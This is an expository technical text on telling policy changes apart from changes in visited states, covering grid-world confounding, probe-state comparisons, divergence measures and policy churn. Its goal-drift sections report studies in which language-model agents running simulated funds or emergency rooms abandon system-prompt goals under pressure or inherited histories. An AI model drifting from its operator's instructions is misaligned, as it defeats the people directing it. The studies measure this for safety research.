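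The policy changed between those two checkpoints, but in states the agent had stopped visiting, so its return in the normal maze didn't reveal the change. The change shows up only when the two checkpoints are compared on the ice. Comparing one checkpoint across the two mazes isolates the effect of the states.

Two other small grid worlds gave similar results. In Key2Door, the agent always picks up a key before walking to a door, so it learns to treat being near the door as proof that it has the key. It fails when the researchers start it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns to ignore which row it is in, since its usual path never leaves the top row. It fails when a sign forces it down to the bottom row. The agent can always see which row it is in, so the problem doesn't depend on memory.

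In results averaged over ten random seeds, agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's runs, failed in all three altered environments. DQN also learns from a store of older experience. It did well with 100,000 stored steps, but when it kept only the latest 10,000, its performance on the ice declined as training went on. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-Maze, but not in Key2Door. DQN's success here doesn't conflict with its failure in Amidar, because stored experience can't include states the agent could never reach.

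One detail didn't fit. PPO normally trains on advantages, and Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that advantages should protect against policy confounding. If a network attends only to location, its estimate of a state's value is an average over everything that happens at that location. An action in a common situation has an advantage close to zero, because that situation dominates the average. An action in a rare situation can differ from the average by a lot. The figures for moving right in the cell beside the door in Key2Door show the effect:

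| Probability that the policy takes the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | +0.006 | −0.994 |

The expected return from moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it, whichever policy the agent follows. Training on these raw returns reinforces moving right on nearly every visit, and the rare visits without the key return zero, which doesn't discourage it. Training on advantages barely changes the policy on visits with the key but strongly discourages moving right on the rare visits without it. The two methods give the same update on average over unlimited data, so advantages help only because training uses small samples.

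PPO did well in all three altered environments when trained on advantages and badly when trained on raw returns. Most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes this benefit. Agents trained with this rescaling failed again in Key2Door, so the rescaling probably explains the earlier result. But the agent trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes through the T-Maze, so some of its robustness may come from visiting more states. Suau claims only that advantages reduce the problem, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

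### Goal drift in language models

A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, but the text it responds to grows with every step. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this growth gradually pulls a model away from its instructions, a tendency called goal drift. The models managed a simulated investment fund, and each step was one quarter of trading. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the text, set the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions. The profitable stocks were heavy emitters, so no purchase could serve both goals.

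The main drift score compares the share of the budget that a model puts into the right stocks with the share it puts there in a baseline run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran every setting with 20 random seeds.

In the first setting, the model received emails and news articles over 30 quarters that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was emissions. Adding an explicit order to ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The baseline runs always included that order, so the scores for the plain prompt combine the effects of the pressure and the wording, both of which are differences in state for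 a language model.

In a harder setting, the prompt told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimise emissions. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed. Longer first phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old holdings. For each model, the 20 runs continued from a single recorded first phase. This reduced noise, but the results could depend on what happened to be in that recording.

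Arike and colleagues then altered the recorded text to find out which part of it mattered. When they replaced the first phase with one repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced all the model's replies with meaningless strings, drift scores rose as the strings accumulated. They concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. A model that copies gibberish can't trade, and the scoring counts a failure to trade as maximum drift, so the test with meaningless strings doesn't distinguish a model that has adopted the wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning.

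Another experiment exchanged histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's history, which it had never done after its own. Most of the individual differences weren't significant, and a large gap remained between the two models on either history. Both the history and the weights seem to have affected drift.

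### Inherited goal drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same trading simulation. Under the original pressure, none drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 quarters. The researchers then took the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit towards emissions, and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. Some models came in two versions, with and without extended reasoning before each reply ("thinking").

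| Model | Trading, own history | Trading, GPT-4o mini's history | Emergency room, GPT-4o mini's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Returned to the goal | Recovered |
| GPT-5-mini | No drift | Returned to the goal | Recovered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No drift | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No drift | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Recovered |
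| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No drift | Adopted the drift | Recovered |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Adopted the drift | Some drift remained |

Menon and colleagues report the trading results as average scores over ten runs, not as the number of runs that drifted. Most models varied considerably from run to run, which suggests that small details of the text can change the outcome. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly said that existing investments counted as part of the budget.

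The score measures what the portfolio contains, from 0 when all the money is in the right stocks to 1 when all of it is in the wrong ones. A model that takes over starts with the score that GPT-4o mini's purchases produced, and has to sell stocks to lower it. The inherited holdings can't explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift after taking over. They matter more in a second test, where the inherited history included a planned switch from emissions to profit. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Qwen3-235B sometimes did this even with its own history. In one run it named the stocks it ought to sell, said it had no explicit orders to sell them, and kept them.

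A model's own history can have the same effect as another model's. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions and left the rest of the text unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched.

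Models that favor the system prompt over later messages do not always resist drift. Menon and colleagues tested for a link by following the system prompt with a user message that demanded the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B obeyed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user.

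In the emergency-room simulation, the system prompt told the model to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity put pressure on it to stop. Drift meant ordering the queue by medical need instead, so a low drift score shows that the model followed the prompt, not that it triaged well. When the models faced this pressure with their own histories, their scores fluctuated more than in the trading simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some drift. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. When the inherited history included a planned switch of goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to recover fully.

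Menon and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They also suggest that the length of the simulation or the models' own values may play a part, but they tested none of these explanations. The environments also differ in how long mistakes last. Patients leave the queue as doctors see them, whereas a badly chosen stock stays in the portfolio until the model sells it. Small differences between models in the emergency room mean little because each setting had only five runs.

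These experiments depend on the weights being fixed, which researchers can't verify for hosted models. Arike and colleagues used dated versions of all four models. The 2026 experiments ran for about six weeks, and some of the models, including GPT-5.1, had undated names, which a provider could in principle point to updated weights. An unannounced update is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, but dated versions would have made it easier to rule out.

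### Whether "drift" is the right word

One can object to the term "drift" because it suggests that something in the agent has moved, when the same weights have only received different text. They would have produced the same action probabilities for that text on the first day. The results on inherited drift support this objection, since Qwen3-235B kept to its goal with one history and abandoned it with another, without any training in between.

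The opposing view is that the accumulated text works as a new policy. Someone who runs a trading agent sees it make different purchases in the same kind of market, under the same instructions. The change also persists. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit after its instructions had changed, its history worked much like a settled disposition, and its next purchase was easier to predict from that history than from the prompt.

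The two views describe the same probabilities. The text consists of the history h and the current situation x, which is the instructions and this quarter's market. The model's policy is π(a|h,x). Each history defines an effective policy over current situations, π_h(a|x) = π(a|h,x). As the history grows, π_h can change while π stays the same.

Suppose wrong purchases become more common as the history grows, while the market and instructions stay the same. The entire rise is a visitation effect if the state is defined as the whole text, but a policy effect if the state is only the current situation. The same choice of definition applies to the robots with frozen weights in the first section, whose actions changed with the stored history while the current input stayed the same.

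The state, as defined earlier, includes memory, so the whole text is part of it, and "drift" refers to a change in behaviour, not in the policy. Arike and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, since they make no claims about what happens inside the model. The distinction is useful in practice because restarting with a clean text should undo a change caused by the history but not a change in the weights.

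The weights may still matter. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B received the same record from GPT-4o mini and acted differently, so a developer might reduce drift either by controlling the text or by training a model that responds to it differently. The two models faced identical text only when they took over, because each model's own replies and purchases then became part of its state.

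## Comparing policies on a fixed set of probe states

The experiments on goal drift froze the policy and changed the states. To find out whether the policy itself has changed, an analyst can do the opposite and present two policies with the same states. A frozen collection of states for this purpose is a probe set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect states, for example from logs or a simulator.
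2. Save everything the policy's choice depends on. For the driving agent, this means the camera image, the speed and anything it remembers, such as a recent near miss. For a language model, it means the whole prefix.
3. Give each saved state to each policy and record the probability of every action, without carrying any action out.
4. Compare the probabilities state by state, and only then average the differences.

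Because neither policy acts, neither can lead itself into different states. If a share w(s) of the probe set consists of state s, the average change in the frequency of an action a is

Σ w(s) [π₂(a|s) − π₁(a|s)]

The visitation distributions d₁ and d₂ don't appear in this sum, so a change in visitation can't produce a difference. If the probes are a random sample of the old policy's visits, the sum estimates the fixed-state policy effect on the old mix of states, which was −0.02 in the driving example. If they are a random sample of the new policy's visits, it estimates the effect on the new mix, which was −0.08. The analyst must be able to draw states from the chosen distribution but doesn't need to know the distribution itself.

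Some systems show only the action they choose. If that choice is partly random, the analyst has to query each state many times. The analyst should also compare two batches of actions from the old policy, which will differ a little by chance. A difference between the old and new policies is evidence of a change only if it is larger than this chance difference.

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, represent a policy as a list of its action distributions on a finite set of states. They note that for deterministic policies in a finite environment, equal lists prove that the policies are the same if the set contains every state. With fewer states, equal lists prove only that the policies agree on those states, though a single genuine difference still proves that the policies differ.

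Comparing the policies' weights cannot replace comparing their outputs on probe states, because rearranging a network's hidden neurons changes the order of its weights but not its outputs. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) points out that such rearrangements do not affect outputs on probe states, which can be compared even between networks with different architectures.

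A comparison that starts from shared states can still reflect differences in the states policies visit if it follows each policy onward. *Lever* (2026), a paper on reusing trained policies, compares them on a fixed set of reference states without running them. But it describes each policy by its expected accumulated features from those states, which depend on the states the policy would visit next. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) distinguishes descriptions based on trajectories, such as the final state or the total reward, from descriptions based on given states. Only descriptions based on given states remove the effect of differences in visitation.

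### Where the probe states come from

| Source of the states | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The old policy's visits | Changes in states that only the new policy reaches |
| The new policy's visits | Changes in states that the new policy now avoids |
| An equal mixture of both | Which policy's states contain the difference |
| A third party's runs | Situations that only these agents get themselves into |
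| Constructed states | How often the states come up in use, if they ever do |

In the earlier example of the trip with a fork, probe states taken from the old policy's visits would show that the two policies choose differently at the fork, but not that they brake differently at the obstacle, because the old policy never reaches it.

Probe states taken from the new policy's visits would have missed the network's change in the Frozen T-Maze, because it occurred in states that the fully trained agent no longer visited. Runs from early in training, when the agent still wandered, probably include those states.

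Probe states from a third party's data favour neither policy, but they may leave out the states where the two policies differ. For example, the car that learned to repeat its last action did well on held-out human driving. On a probe set of human drives, it would agree with a sound policy almost everywhere, because human drivers rarely keep braking after pressing the pedal once by mistake.

If half the probe states come from the old policy's visits and half from the new policy's, the disagreement rate is the average of the rates on the two halves. Suppose one update to a self-driving car's software produces disagreements in 6% of the old policy's states and 6% of the new policy's, while another produces them in 1% and 11%. The mixture gives 6% for both updates. The first update changes what the car does in situations its operators already know. The second rarely changes what the car does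 on familiar roads, but those few changes lead it into situations where the two policies disagree more often.

It is therefore better to report the rates on old and new visits separately. The mixture's rate can still serve as a single warning of change, since the rate on either source is at most twice as high. If the two policies had identical action probabilities in every state the old one could visit, they would visit the same states in the same environment, and both rates would be zero. A rate of 1% doesn't guarantee that they visit the same states, because one different turn can take the car to another part of town.

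The analyst must also decide how to sample states from a given source. Parker-Holder and colleagues drew states at random, which gives common states more weight. They also tried choosing dissimilar states and rarely visited ones, and found that their method wasn't very sensitive to the choice. But they were training groups of agents to behave differently from one another, which depends less on the choice of states than finding a rare change does. One version of their method also drew fresh states from the latest round of training. That allows a fair comparison of agents within a round, but comparing this month's policy with last month's requires keeping the same states.

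### Learned probe states

Instead of collecting states, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, used a training algorithm to create them. They wanted to predict a policy's return without running it, and called their method network fingerprinting. One of their tests was Cart Pole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced:

1. They generated 1,000 policy networks with random weights and ran each for 100 episodes to measure its returns.
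2. They filled 20 probe states with random noise.
3. They fed the probe states to a policy and joined its outputs into one list, the fingerprint. With two possible actions in each state, it had 40 numbers.
4. A second network, the evaluator, predicted the policy's distribution of returns from the fingerprint.
5. They traced the prediction error back through the evaluator and the policy network to the probe states. They then adjusted the evaluator's weights and the numbers in the probe states to reduce the error, without altering the policy.
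6. They repeated this with further batches of policies, for 3,000 training steps.

The fifth step is possible because a neural network's output changes smoothly with its input as well as with its weights, so we can use calculus to find whether to raise or lower each number in a probe state.

The evaluator's training data contained only policies with an expected return of 30 or less, out of a possible 100. Harb and colleagues then adjusted the weights of new policies to raise the evaluator's predictions. The adjusted policies came close to the best possible return, so the 20 probe states must have captured much of what determines success at the task. When the evaluator received the raw weights of multi-layer policies instead, the method failed.

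Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, combined fingerprinting with continuous training of the policy. They chose the evaluator V and the K probe states s̃₁ to s̃ₖ together, to minimise the average over past policies of

[V(π(s̃₁), …, π(s̃ₖ)) − return]²

They usually used 200 probe states, but also tried far fewer. Three of their tasks came from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Swimmer (a jointed worm), Hopper (a single leg), and Walker (a pair of legs).

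| Task | Final return with 200 probe states | With fewer probe states |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 349 | 314 with 5 |
| Hopper | 2,969 | 2,790 with 5 |
| Walker | 2,333 | At least 50 needed to exceed 2,000 |

A good policy's actions in a few states can be enough to train a new network that performs almost as well. In Swimmer, a network trained from random weights to match a policy's actions in three states earned a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. The three states were picked by hand from five learned ones. In Hopper, five states were enough to train a network that earned 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original.

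The experiment shows that a new network fitted to three of a Swimmer policy's actions can earn nearly the same return. The new network may still act differently from the original in many states, and another network could match the same three actions and fail everywhere else, so the result doesn't show that three probes are enough to detect a change in the policy. The number of probes needed also depends on what kind of policy is possible. If an action is a weighted sum of four inputs, four well-chosen probes determine all the weights, and so the action in every state, but no such small number is enough for a large neural network.

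Probe states trained to predict return can also miss any change that doesn't affect return. Suppose an update makes the car pass obstacles on the right instead of the left, and the reward is the same either way. Detecting this change wouldn't reduce the prediction error, so training doesn't adjust the probe states to detect it.

Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, shows how probe states can miss a difference between policies. A bug in the version of MuJoCo that Faccio and colleagues used set all of Ant's contact forces to zero. Those inputs carried no information, and training moved the corresponding 84 numbers in the probe states to almost exactly zero. If the bug were fixed, two policies could respond quite differently to contact forces and still look identical on these probes.

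Researchers have also trained probe states for other purposes. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2024) used them to predict errors in a network's estimates of future reward, so that an agent could explore where the errors were large. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) trained them so that another network could imitate the outputs of the network being studied. Imitation is a better target for detecting changes, because it counts differences in output whether or not they affect reward. But Herrmann et al. measured imitation on recorded runs, so states outside those runs still had little influence.

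An analyst who uses a probe set for monitoring should keep it out of training. Faccio and colleagues improved their policies by changing the actions in the probe states until the predicted return rose. After a policy has been trained this way, good results on the same probes are weak evidence of how it behaves in other states.

### Agents with memory

The robots that had to return a block to its tray responded differently to the same image when their stored histories differed. A probe set for such agents therefore needs several histories for each observation. Galozy (2026) formally defines this kind of comparison in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*.

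The policy is written π(a|o,h), where o is the current observation and h is the agent's internal state, including its memory. Here a probe p is an interaction that puts the agent into some internal state before the test. The policy's response profile is its average action distribution over the internal states that the probe can produce:

R(p,o) = E[π(·|o,h)], with h produced by p

At a fixed observation o*, the distance between two policies is the largest difference between their profiles for any probe in the set P:

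maxₚ Σₐ |R₁(p,o*)(a) − R₂(p,o*)(a)|

The distance runs from 0 to 2. If it is at most ε, the policies are ε-equivalent at that observation, relative to P.

Suppose the old driving software brakes before an obstacle with probability 0.95 in the minute after a near miss and 0.8 otherwise, while the new version brakes with probability 0.8 in both cases. If every probe history is uneventful, the distance is zero. Adding one history with a near miss in the last minute raises it to 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, since the probabilities of braking and not braking both differ by 0.15. Galozy makes the general point that policies are trivially equivalent if the probes don't bring out their differences.

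Averaging in the response profile can also hide differences between policies. Suppose a probe leaves the agent with either of two memories equally often. A policy that always brakes after one and never after the other then has the same profile as one that brakes half the time after both. Using each history as a separate probe avoids this.

Galozy also measures how much a single policy's actions at o* depend on which of two probes came before it. In one experiment, an agent sees a signal with two possible values, then matches a series of random bits, and finally receives an observation that is the same in every run. To earn the final reward, it must remember the original signal and choose the matching action.

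Agents first learned this task with both signals equally common, until the distance between their responses to the two signals exceeded 1.90. Training then continued with one signal more common than the other. When the common signal appeared in 98% of runs, the agents' return in that environment stayed close to the best possible, but fell when the rare signal became the common one. The distance between their responses had dropped to an average of 1.37 over ten training runs, compared with 1.94 with a 60 to 40 split. The second phase also used a smaller reward for success, but this applied to both splits, so it can't explain the gap between them.

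The policy had changed, but neither its return in the skewed environment nor a probe set containing only the common signal would have revealed much of the change. A probe set with both histories would, as long as the test compared the old policy with the new one for each history. The distance between a single policy's responses to the two histories can stay the same while every response changes. In a construction Galozy uses for a proof, one policy responds to the first signal as another responds to the second, and vice versa. This distance is the same for both policies, even if they never choose the same action for the same signal.

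If the two networks have memory, it is safer to save the whole sequence of inputs and feed it to both, so that each builds its own memory, than to copy one network's memory into the other. Copying can make identical policies look different. For example, if the new network is the old one with its hidden neurons rearranged, the two have the same policy, but the copied numbers would end up in the wrong places.

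A language model's history is text, so two models can receive an identical prefix. Replaying real conversations with a new model relies on the same idea. The weights didn't change during the six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, so replaying saved conversations with their earlier reasoning intact and the same effort setting should have produced the same action probabilities throughout. That result would have directed attention to the software around the model.

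### How much agreement proves

If an analyst knows that a system is running one of a few known policies, they can identify which one with a small number of probes. Herrmann and colleagues prove that n − 1 probes are always enough to identify one of n distinct deterministic functions, if the analyst knows all n. For two known versions of the driving software, one probe is enough, provided the analyst knows a state in which the versions differ.

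Choosing each probe based on earlier outputs never increases the number of probes needed in the worst case, and for some sets of functions it reduces that number exponentially. For example, 1,024 policies could be the leaves of a binary tree with ten levels of branch points, where each branch point is a probe state and a policy's output there shows which state to probe next. Ten successive probes would identify the policy, but a fixed set would need at least the 512 states on the last level, because each is the only state that separates a particular pair of policies. In tests on recurrent networks, adaptive probes did much better than fixed ones on networks trained on formal languages, but about equally well on networks trained on handwritten digits.

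In a before-and-after comparison, adaptive probing may lead to different states for the two policies. The analyst can make the comparison fair by pooling all the states and querying both policies on every one.

An unannounced update won't be on anyone's list of candidates, so the analyst usually has to rely on sampling. Suppose 300 probe states, drawn independently from some distribution, contain no disagreement state, meaning that the two policies choose the same action in all of them. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

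p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If two policies choose the same action on all 300 probe states, the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one disagreement with more than 95% probability. The bound for n probes with no disagreements is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 states. For stochastic policies, the analyst first needs a measure of action divergence and a threshold for what counts as a disagreement.

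The calculation assumes the states are drawn independently. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive may all show the same parked lorry and provide little more evidence than a single frame. Drawing one state from each of 300 separate drives avoids this problem.

The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the probe states were drawn. Suppose the two versions of the driving software disagree whenever there is a pedestrian at night, and only then, and that such states make up 0.5% of those in the old district. A sample of 300 states has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of including none of them and so showing no disagreement. If the car moves to a district where they make up 10% of states, the versions will disagree ten times as often as the 1% bound allowed.

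If an analyst knows that no state is more than 20 times as common in the new district as in the old one, the disagreement rate can be at most 20 times as high there, so a bound of 1% becomes one of about 20%. Probes from the old district give no bound for states that never occurred there, however many probes are used. Learned or hand-built probes give no bound either, because they aren't a random sample of the states the agent will meet.

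Even a 1% disagreement rate can matter over a whole run. In a run of 100 decisions, it allows an average of one disagreement, and one can be enough to separate two agents, as in Kanervisto and colleagues' doorway example.

### Impossible and unfamiliar states

Learned probe states start as noise, and training doesn't require them to be possible. Two of the five states that were enough to train a Hopper policy don't correspond to any valid position of the simulated leg. Hand-built states can also be impossible, for example if an engineer pastes a pedestrian into an image at the wrong size.

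A difference on an impossible state shows that the policy has changed, because a policy assigns probabilities to actions in every state. But the difference may never affect behaviour. Training puts no direct constraint on a network's outputs in states that never occur, so harmless retraining can alter them. An analyst who gives these differences the same weight as the others could raise an alarm about an update that no user would notice.

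Some unfamiliar states are worth keeping as probes. The edited Amidar boards and the ice in the T-Maze were unfamiliar, and they exposed weaknesses that could matter once the environment changed. It helps to label each probe as visited, reachable but unvisited, or impossible, and to report the results for each group.

A probe state can also be informative even if it resembles no state the agent visits. In Swimmer, the agent never came close to one of the three states used to train the new network, but fitting that state made the network choose positive actions whenever the agent was far from the other two. One set of weights produces the actions in all states, so policies that differ on a state the agent never visits may also differ on states it does visit. The analyst has to test both policies on states from real runs to find out.

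## Measuring how differently two policies act in the same state

When an analyst queries two policies on a probe set, each state yields two sets of action probabilities. An action divergence turns each pair into a single number. The analyst can then find the states where the policy changed most, or average the change over the whole probe set. Several common divergences rank the same changes differently.

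### The common divergences

For example, the driving agent's probability of braking before an obstacle falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so its probability of not braking rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

The crudest measure is whether the most probable action has changed. Here it hasn't, because braking is still more probable. An analyst can use this measure even when a system outputs only its most probable action. But it misses any change in the probabilities that leaves the same action most probable, and it is undefined when two actions tie for most probable.

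Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TV = ½ Σₐ |π₂(a|s) − π₁(a|s)|

For the obstacle state this is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. (Galozy's distance between response profiles uses the same sum without the half.) Total variation always exists and lies between 0 and 1. It is also the lowest probability with which the two versions of the software can act differently, however they share random numbers. Suppose both draw the same random number between 0 and 1, and each brakes if the number is below its braking probability. They act differently only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens 20% of the time.

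For a single state, the KL divergence used earlier in the chain rule is

KL(π₁‖π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a|s) log[π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)]

With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats, KL(old‖new) is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) = 0.092, and KL(new‖old) is the 0.105 found earlier. KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the first policy sometimes takes an action that the second never takes.

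The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each policy with their average, m = ½(π₁ + π₂):

JS = ½ KL(π₁‖m) + ½ KL(π₂‖m)

In the example, m gives braking a probability of 0.7, and the divergence is 0.024. The divergence is the same whichever policy comes first, and it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.693).

The table applies these measures to four changes in the probability of braking.

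| | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 1 → 0.999 | 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top action changed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 |
| KL(old‖new) | 0.092 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | Infinite |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.105 | 0.0008 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.693 |

When the probability of braking falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the most likely action changes, although the car behaves almost as before. When it falls from 1 to 0.999, the car occasionally does something it never did before, and only KL(new‖old) shows a large change. KL(new‖old) therefore suits an analyst watching for new actions, while KL(old‖new) is more sensitive to actions the agent has given up.

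However, KL(new‖old) is infinite only because the old policy never fails to brake. If it failed one time in a billion, the divergence would be only about 0.013. An analyst who estimates the probabilities from a hundred queries can't tell these cases apart. The usual remedy is to add a small probability to every action, but the result then depends heavily on the probability chosen.

None of these measures accounts for how far apart two actions are, which matters for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Suppose the old software always steers at 2° in some state. If the new software always steers at 2.1°, total variation is 1, Jensen–Shannon is 0.693 and KL is infinite. Steering at 20° would give the same three values. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1° in the first case and 18° in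 the second.

Many controllers draw the angle from a normal distribution instead of fixing it. If two such distributions have the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart, their KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²) and their Wasserstein distance is δ. A shift of 1° therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.125 when σ is 2° and 50 when σ is 0.1°. An agent whose actions become less random as it trains will seem to change more and more by KL divergence, even if its mean steering angle shifts by the same amount each time.

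The Wasserstein distance also has drawbacks. If an action combines a steering angle with a brake pressure, the analyst has to decide how many degrees count as much as one unit of pressure. The distance has no upper limit unless the actions have one, and it can be infinite for distributions with very heavy tails. It also gives little weight to rare extremes, since a 0.1% chance of swerving by 20° adds only 0.02°. If braking and not braking are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance for that choice equals the total variation of 0.2.

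### Averaging over states

Like the fixed-state policy effect, an average divergence depends on the mix of states. The two versions of the driving software differ only in states just before an obstacle, where KL(old‖new) is 0.092. The same policy change therefore gives an average of 0.1 × 0.092 = 0.009 if those states make up 10% of the total and 0.4 × 0.092 = 0.037 if they make up 40%.

Anyone who reports an average divergence has to specify the measure, the states it covers and how they are weighted, and, for KL, the direction. The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed across states. An average total variation of 0.01 could mean that the policies differ by one percentage point in every state, or that they take completely different actions in one state in a hundred and are identical in the rest. It therefore helps to also report the share of states where the divergence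 exceeds some threshold.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, compares each model before and after reinforcement learning by averaging KL(initial‖final) over 200 recorded runs. It uses the same runs for every pair, so differences in the KL values can't come from differences in the states visited. The paper also reports each final model's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over actions, but calculates it from the model's own runs. Differences in entropy between the models could therefore come partly from the states they visited.

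### Policy churn

A fixed-state comparison can prove that a policy has changed but give little evidence of whether the change matters. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that ordinary training changes policies far faster than most specialists expected.

They studied two agents on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game. One was DoubleDQN, a refinement of the DQN that Witty and colleagues tested on Amidar, and the other was a variant of R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Like DQN, both take the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves. Without the random moves, the policy is deterministic, so total variation in a state is 1 if the top action has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The average over states is the share of states in which the top action changed.

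Each agent already kept an older copy of its network as part of its training algorithm. When the copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers compared the two networks' top actions on states drawn from the agent's store of past experience. A single update changed the top action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 of the million steps in the store, so nearly all of the states where the top action changed were not used in that update.

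This is called policy churn. A DQN-like agent makes about ten million updates in training, so at this rate its greedy action in the average state changes about a million times. By comparison, a small network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times.

They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states. The measured answer was about one, but the guesses ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000.

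Churn continued after the agents' scores stopped changing, with about 5% of top actions still changing at each update. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal, though churn there eventually faded when the researchers removed the agent's random exploratory moves. A stable policy isn't necessarily a good one. In Freeway, two of the three runs collapsed to a score of zero, and those two churned much less than the successful one.

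### The control with fixed data

The researchers compared both networks on the same states, so a change in which states the agent visited could have contributed to churn only through training. A changed policy visits different states, and the training data from those states changes the policy again. In Pong, for example, the agent might keep switching between equally good moves, and each switch would alter the data for the next update.

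Schaul and colleagues broke this loop with a set-up called a forked tandem:

1. They trained a DoubleDQN agent normally for 50 million frames of play.
2. They froze a copy of its network and let the copy do all the playing from then on.
3. The original network went on learning from the copy's data but had no influence on play, so the distribution of states it learned from stayed fixed.

Churn remained high in the five games tested. The learner's targets could still move, because DQN trains each value estimate partly on its other estimates. A further test replaced those targets with returns calculated from the recorded play, and churn stayed at a similar level.

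Of the restrictions tested, only freezing every layer of the network except the last reduced churn sharply. The researchers favor the hypothesis that churn needs both noisy updates and a deep network, in which an update for one state can change the output in all others. But the control does rule out a shifting state distribution as the main cause, at least in these agents.

### Changes that make little difference

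An agent can change its choices constantly and keep the same score if the choices hardly matter. Schaul and colleagues use the term null space for the set of all policies with the same value as a given policy in every state. This set can be large. An agent in an open room might reach the same place by going up and then left, or left and then up, and a falling agent may get the same result from every button.

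They tested this idea in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, and which is small enough that they could calculate the exact value of every action. Long after the agents had learned to play perfectly, churn was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference, such as when the ball was still high up. It became steadily rarer in states where a wrong move would lose the ball.

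In the Atari experiments, the agents didn't swap mainly between actions that do the same thing throughout a game. When the researchers gave an agent three copies of every action, its swaps didn't concentrate on the copies either. Action values still seem to play a part, because an algorithm that deliberately widens the gap between the best action's estimated value and the others' reduced churn substantially.

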